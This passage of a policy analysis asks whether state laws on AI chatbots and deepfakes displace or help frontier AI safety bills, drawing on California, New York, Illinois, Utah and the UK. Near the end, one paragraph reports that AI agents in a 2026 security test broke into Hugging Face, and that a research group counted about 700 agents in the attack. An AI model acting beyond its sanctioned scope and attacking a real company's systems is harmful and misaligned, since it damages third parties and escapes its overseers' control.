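When enforcement staff are stretched, routine documents will probably suffer more than serious incidents. A report that a model has helped cause deaths would get attention in any office, however many complaints were waiting. But if ten large developers register in New York, DIGIT will receive 40 quarterly risk assessments a year, all of them technical and none about a particular victim. Staff who are short of time could file them without reading them closely, and nobody outside the office would know. This is close to what happened with Local Law 144, where the department reviewed companies but missed most of the problems.

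Technical staff are scarce across state government. StateScoop cites a November 2026 survey by an association of government chief information officers in which 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. The survey covered how states manage their own use of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about enforcement, but it suggests that an attorney general can't easily borrow specialists from another agency.

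### Ways to reduce the load

New York requires large frontier developers to register and pay assessments, so DIGIT may not have to compete with schools and hospitals for all of its budget. The charge is likely to be minor for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The main drawback is that DIGIT would depend on a few companies that would have an interest in keeping the office small.

A private right of action lets the people harmed bring cases themselves. Oregon's 2026 chatbot law, SB 1546, includes one, and California's SB 243 lets an injured user recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These suits cost the attorney general almost nothing, but companies and courts bear the expense, and some companies will settle weak claims because a trial would cost more. Including a private right of action may also endanger a bill, because businesses strongly oppose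 such clauses.

Private lawsuits wouldn't work well for enforcing frontier laws. A developer that ignores its own safety framework may not have injured anyone yet, and outsiders can't see the confidential reports that would prove the violation. But if parents bring their own chatbot cases, the attorney general's staff could have more time for enforcing frontier laws.

Third-party audits move technical testing to private firms. Illinois will require them for large frontier developers from 2028, and a proposed successor to the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). In September 2026, Newsom ordered California officials to speed up a system for independent safety audits of AI models. Developers would pay for most of the auditing, but a state that licenses auditors has to check their qualifications,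 and someone still has to read the results. New York City's Local Law 144 already relied on independent audits, and the city still missed apparent violations by companies.

States can also share enforcement work. They have long done this in consumer cases. In October 2026, for example, 18 attorneys general won a $664 million settlement from Snap Finance, a lease-to-own company. In a joint frontier case, one technical team could examine a model for several states. But joint cases take time to organise, and the states have to agree on what to demand. Only California, New York and Illinois could sue under a full frontier law, so other states would have to rely on consumer law.

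The three states could at least avoid reviewing the same incident separately. New York's law lets DIGIT share incident reports with other government authorities. California's emergency office can designate federal reporting rules at least as strict as its own, which developers can then follow instead. This would save work for developers and the office, but it requires a federal rule that strict.

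## What happened to the frontier bills

Frontier bills can fail for at least four reasons: legislators run out of time, leaders prefer another AI bill, opponents object to the content, or the federal government presses a state to drop the bill. A failure would be direct evidence of displacement if legislators ran out of time or leaders put a present-harm bill first.

The best-known frontier bills got into trouble because of their content or federal pressure. But others failed with almost no public explanation, and those are the most likely to have been crowded out.

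### California's veto and second attempt

The California legislature had time to pass SB 1047. The Senate passed it 32–1 in May 2024, according to the website California Compute, and the Assembly followed on August 28 by 41–9, the tally in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation", the law firm Linklaters reports, and the Chamber of Commerce urged a veto. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* describes an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry, which California members of Congress, led by Nancy Pelosi, joined late.

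Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. That month he signed 18 other AI bills by MultiState's count, or 17 by Linklaters'. The largest group covered deepfakes and other synthetic content, and the rest covered subjects such as health insurers and AI lessons in schools.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that smaller models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, so the bill might give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems can do. MultiState found this puzzling because nobody had reported the governor taking part in the long negotiations over the bill. He may therefore have had reasons other than the ones he stated.

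The veto message also contains the best evidence in these histories for displacement. Newsom pointed to "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Those laws may have made the veto easier to defend by showing that he had acted on AI. But he cited them as examples of policy informed by experts, not as a reason to leave catastrophic risk alone, and he wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also vetoed four other AI bills that season, including one to limit testing of self-driving trucks, so he wasn't approving every bill on present harms.

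Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier bill, on September 29, 2025, which suggests that the laws of 2024 had not satisfied him. California legislators considered 48 AI bills in 2025, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025). The Senate gave SB 53 final approval early on Saturday, September 13 (Ha, 2025, *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*), after a "tumultuous year of negotiations" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). When Newsom signed it, 11 other AI bills were waiting for his decision. He then signed eight of them, including the companion chatbot law, SB 243, and vetoed three.

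One of the three was AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots. Newsom said it could amount to a ban on companion chatbots for minors, and that SB 243 would provide the necessary protections. He did use one AI law as a reason against another here, but both dealt with the same problem. The two bills had also competed for supporters. After legislators weakened SB 243, child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media dropped it and backed AB 1064 instead, according to Tech Policy Press.

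AI bills therefore compete when a governor can treat one as a substitute for another. Newsom didn't argue that a chatbot law made safety plans for frontier models unnecessary, and that claim would have been hard to defend. On both chatbots and frontier models, he vetoed a strict bill and signed a lighter one, which suggests that he cared more about the burden on companies than about whether the harm was present or future.

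### New York's rewritten bill

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. A month earlier, the state had enacted rules on companion chatbots, which legislators had "slipped into a budget bill", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Because the budget had to pass anyway, the chatbot rules needed no separate floor vote and probably took up little of the time legislators had for the RAISE Act.

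RAISE faced its greatest difficulty after the legislature passed it. The bill reached Governor Kathy Hochul only in December, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). New York governors can agree to sign a bill in return for a promise from legislative leaders to pass a second bill changing it, known as a "chapter amendment". Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of RAISE with the text of California's SB 53, and reportedly threatened a veto otherwise.

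City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes a stalemate that ended in a compromise. The sponsors, Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but lost a ban on releasing unsafe models, and the maximum fines fell from $30 million to $3 million. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that Hochul signed the bill on December 19, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

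In her approval message, Hochul objected to the original bill's content, saying that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The industry had fought the bill too. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors complained of "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the political action committee Leading the Future planned to campaign against Bores's run for Congress and called the earlier version of the bill an example of "patchwork" state laws.

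Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) reports that Hochul signed several other bills on AI and social media, and rejected one on health data, in the same weeks that she was deciding on RAISE. There is no sign that any of these bills caused RAISE to lose its stronger provisions.

The bill that weakened RAISE was another frontier law, California's SB 53. It gave Governor Hochul a lighter text to offer instead of a veto, and because California had already adopted it, she could present it as the reasonable standard. SB 53 may also have saved RAISE, because without a tested alternative she might have vetoed it.

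### Illinois and the support of OpenAI

Illinois's SB 315 passed more easily than the other frontier laws. It cleared the legislature on May 27, 2026, by 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026). Republicans cast all five votes against it. The trade groups that objected to its audits won over very few legislators.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported SB 315. According to Capitol News Illinois, OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that the company was open to a coordinated approach by the states. Anthropic also backed the bill and, in a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats, described itself as the first AI lab to do so.

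OpenAI probably changed its position more because of the frontier laws already in force than because of any deepfake or chatbot law. By 2026 it had to comply with SB 53 in California and was preparing for RAISE in New York, so a similar law in Illinois added little except the audits. When Hochul signed RAISE, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called it "a real step towards forging a national standard", according to the radio station WAMC (2025).

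Other AI bills don't seem to have held SB 315 back. Legislators announced it in May as part of a package of eight bills, and it passed two weeks later. Some evidence suggests that concern about existing harms eased its passage. Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, argued that lawmakers couldn't take the same approach to AI as they had to social media, according to the Daily Herald. Her case for acting early drew on regret over the failure to regulate social media, rather than on an earlier AI bill.

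### Utah and the White House

Utah's HB 286 is the clearest case of a frontier bill that federal pressure helped to stop. It is also a good test of whether addressing present harms helps frontier rules pass, because its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, combined frontier rules with child safety.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) applied to the same developers as SB 53 and required them to publish plans for both public safety and child protection. The child protection plans covered chatbots that minors were likely to use and that had at least one million monthly users, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Fiefia argued for the bill by telling the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. Raine's family says in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him, KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on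 an AI bill* (2026) reports.

This combination seemed to work at first. A committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) approved the bill 8–0 on January 27. On February 5 the House "circled" it, setting it aside without a vote. A week later the White House called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026).

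UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) puts the memo a few days before the House set the bill aside, but the dated record in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) puts it afterward, so the memo itself can't have caused the first delay. Private pressure might have caused it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on February 15 that White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

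Some of the Utah leaders the White House was pressing already had doubts about the bill. On January 22, Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore said the bill could conflict with Trump's executive order and needed work so that it wouldn't dictate how companies develop their models, according to Deseret News (2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz later said he understood the administration's concerns about states making rules that touch on national security.

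The child-safety provisions in HB 286 won it allies and probably committee votes, but the White House still treated it as a frontier bill. The administration opposed it despite the child-safety exemption in Trump's order, as the law firm Mintz (2026) points out. The parents' group ParentsRISE! asked state leaders to save the bill, without success.

Utah legislators were also considering HB 438, a bill on companion chatbots that could have crowded out HB 286. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, reports that Schultz promised the House would "for sure" move forward with HB 438 while it continued to study HB 286. Leaders therefore put the present-harm bill first. But Fiefia sponsored both bills, and Schultz attributed his caution about HB 286 to the federal government's concerns, not to a lack of room for two AI bills.

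Lack of time wasn't the problem either, since the House had 29 days left when it set HB 286 aside. Utah's legislators passed 541 of a record 1,015 bills in their 45-day session (McKellar, Cabrera and colleagues, *2026 Utah Legislature ends with feelings of one long 'Groundhog Day'*, 2026), including HB 276, a deepfake bill that the governor signed on March 24 (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026).

The chatbot bill also failed, so if leaders gave up HB 286 to help it pass, the plan didn't work. The House passed the chatbot bill 68–1 on February 20, but the Senate voted it down 12–15 on March 5, according to the bill tracker of the advocacy group Better Utah.

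According to Keith, Fiefia withdrew HB 286 and plans to bring it back in 2027. He will do so as a senator, because he beat incumbent Dan McCay 69.5% to 30.5% in the June primary, Broadband Breakfast reports. He may also have more support from Governor Spencer Cox. In February Cox defended the states' right to regulate AI mainly by talking about sexualized chatbots sold to children. By September he was calling for a national framework with whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, both of which were in HB 286 (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*).

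### Bills that failed quietly

Most frontier bills attract far less attention than these. A handful of states besides Illinois considered bills like California's and New York's in 2026, by Babwah Brennen's account, and none of those bills had become law by July. Three examples show how little one can learn from such cases:

- Nebraska's frontier bill can't have failed for lack of a hearing, since the state guarantees one. But each Nebraska senator can name only one priority bill per session, and other bills often never reach a floor debate. A senator who chose a chatbot bill could leave a frontier bill stranded without ever opposing it.
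- Tennessee's bill also failed. Republicans control the state, so federal pressure like that in Utah is a plausible cause, as is simple lack of interest.
- Illinois's HB 4705, which combined frontier and chatbot duties, probably lost priority to another AI bill, but the bill that won, SB 315, was a frontier bill.

The table classifies the failures, including the stronger version of RAISE that Hochul refused to sign unchanged.

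| Bill | What happened | Most likely cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Veto in 2024 | Opposition on substance | High |
| RAISE, original text, New York | Governor's rewrite in 2025 | Opposition on substance | High |
| HB 286, Utah | No House vote in 2026 | Federal pressure, helped by state leaders' own doubts | Fairly high |
| HB 4705, Illinois | Not enacted in 2026 | Lost priority to another frontier bill | Low |
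| Nebraska's and Tennessee's bills | Not enacted in 2026 | Unknown | – |

None of these is a clear case of a frontier bill losing time or its place on the agenda to a present-harm bill. This is weak evidence against crowding out, because displacement would leave almost no trace. A committee chair who spends the spring on chatbot bills doesn't have to announce that a frontier bill lost out.

The official record of HB 286 doesn't show why the bill failed. Better Utah lists its last steps as a return to the House Rules Committee on March 3 and then a transfer to the file of bills not passed. A bill that had simply run out of time could have the same entries. The White House's role is known only because Axios obtained the memo and someone described the private conversations.

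The famous bills are also a biased sample, because a bill becomes famous by getting far in the legislature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that legislators introduce 12 frontier bills and five get extensive news coverage. Chatbot bills crowd out none of those five, but they crowd out three of the other seven. Crowding out has then stopped a quarter of all frontier bills, yet someone who studied only the five in the news would conclude that it never happens.

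### Whether the most active states have frontier laws

California and New York pass a lot of AI laws. MultiState counted nine in California in 2025, including SB 53, and ten in New York. States that passed any AI laws that year averaged about 3.5, according to New York University's figures. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two trackers define AI laws differently.

States that pass other AI laws don't always pass frontier laws, however. Utah enacted the first state law aimed specifically at generative AI, in 2024, and Colorado passed the first broad law on algorithmic discrimination, but neither has a frontier law. Of the 46 states that enacted AI laws in 2025, only two enacted a frontier law.

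Two other features of a state seem to matter more than this: having a full-time legislature, and having Democrats in control of the governorship and both chambers. Full-time legislatures meet for most of the year and have professional staff, so they pass more laws on every subject. NCSL classes ten state legislatures as full-time or close to it. The table combines the two features, using party control in mid-2026.

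| | Democratic control | Divided or Republican control |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time or nearly full-time legislature | 5 states: California, New York and Illinois have frontier laws; Massachusetts and Hawaii don't | 5 states, no frontier laws |
| Other legislatures | 11 states, no full frontier laws; Connecticut has a partial one | 29 states, no frontier laws |

All three full frontier laws come from a group of five states. If three states were picked at random from the 50, the chance that all three would be in that group is about 1 in 2,000. This figure exaggerates the pattern, because it is easy to find a group that fits after seeing which states passed the laws. Still, membership in the group matches which states passed full frontier laws much better than a state's number of AI laws does.

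A fair test of facilitation would check whether, within that group, the three states with frontier laws had done more on present harms than Massachusetts and Hawaii. Five states are too few to settle the question, and Massachusetts may still pass a frontier law. State senator Barry Finegold introduced a frontier bill there in October 2025, modeled on California's.

The location of AI companies is a further complication. In his veto message, Newsom claimed that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A state with so many has more reason and more power to regulate them, but it also faces more lobbying and has more to lose if they leave. Their presence may help explain why California went first, but it evidently isn't necessary, since Illinois passed the strictest of the three laws and none of the largest frontier developers is based there.

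Chatbot laws will provide a better test over the next few years, though one year is too short to tell. None of the eight Republican-controlled states that passed chatbot or similar laws in the first half of 2026 has a frontier law. If chatbot laws make frontier laws easier to pass, some of these states should pass one sooner than Republican-controlled states without a chatbot law.

### The United Kingdom

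Displacement should be easier to see in the UK, because the government controls most of the House of Commons' time. Each session has room for only a few dozen government bills, and a bill that ministers don't want to bring forward has little chance of passing.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, the UK government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models. By autumn 2026 it had not introduced such a bill.

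Rules on deepfakes did pass during this period, but as parts of larger bills. The Online Safety Act 2023 had already made it a crime to share intimate deepfakes without consent, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create them. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, had campaigned for the second offence through her own bill before the government added such an offence to the data bill. Because the offences took up only a few clauses in legislation that ministers were passing anyway, they can't have taken the slot that a frontier bill needed.

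The Guardian reported in February 2025 that UK ministers had delayed the frontier bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work. Members of the Lords had just spent weeks fighting the government over copyright in the data bill.

That dispute is better evidence of displacement than the deepfake offences are. Artists' complaints about AI concern a present harm, and they seem to have turned a short bill on a few developers into a larger and more contentious one. The displacement came from the growth of the frontier bill itself rather than from competition with a separate bill for legislative time. American sponsors who write omnibus bills run the same risk.

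### Industry support, lighter bills and the 2026 break-ins

California's governor vetoed a frontier bill in 2024, and the Illinois House passed one unanimously in 2026. States also passed many more present-harm laws over those years, but other explanations for the frontier bills' progress fit the details better.

The bills became less demanding. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The laws that passed rely mainly on disclosure, which companies objected to less. After September 2025, sponsors also had a text that one governor had signed and the industry could accept.

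A frontier bill's failure can also help the next one. SB 1047 failed late in the process because of its content, and it came back as SB 53 with more support. An earlier bill helping a later one fits the facilitation hypothesis, but here the earlier bill was also a frontier bill, not one on present harms.

AI systems also began to cause the kind of trouble that frontier laws are meant to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. An incident like this could persuade legislators far more quickly than years of work on chatbots.

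But the break-in came too late to explain any of the existing state frontier laws. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May, and Pritzker signed it on July 6, days before the break-in. The break-in could explain some later events, including Cox's call in September for mandatory safety reports, although he had favored AI regulation for years.

The incidents will make the 2027 sessions harder to interpret. If Utah passes Fiefia's bill, people who think bills on present harms help frontier bills pass could credit its child-protection plans and the chatbot bill he took through the House, but his seat in the Senate, a more sympathetic governor and the recent example of AI agents attacking a real company could also explain the result. A fairer test would compare Utah with Republican states where legislators saw the same news but had done little work on chatbots.
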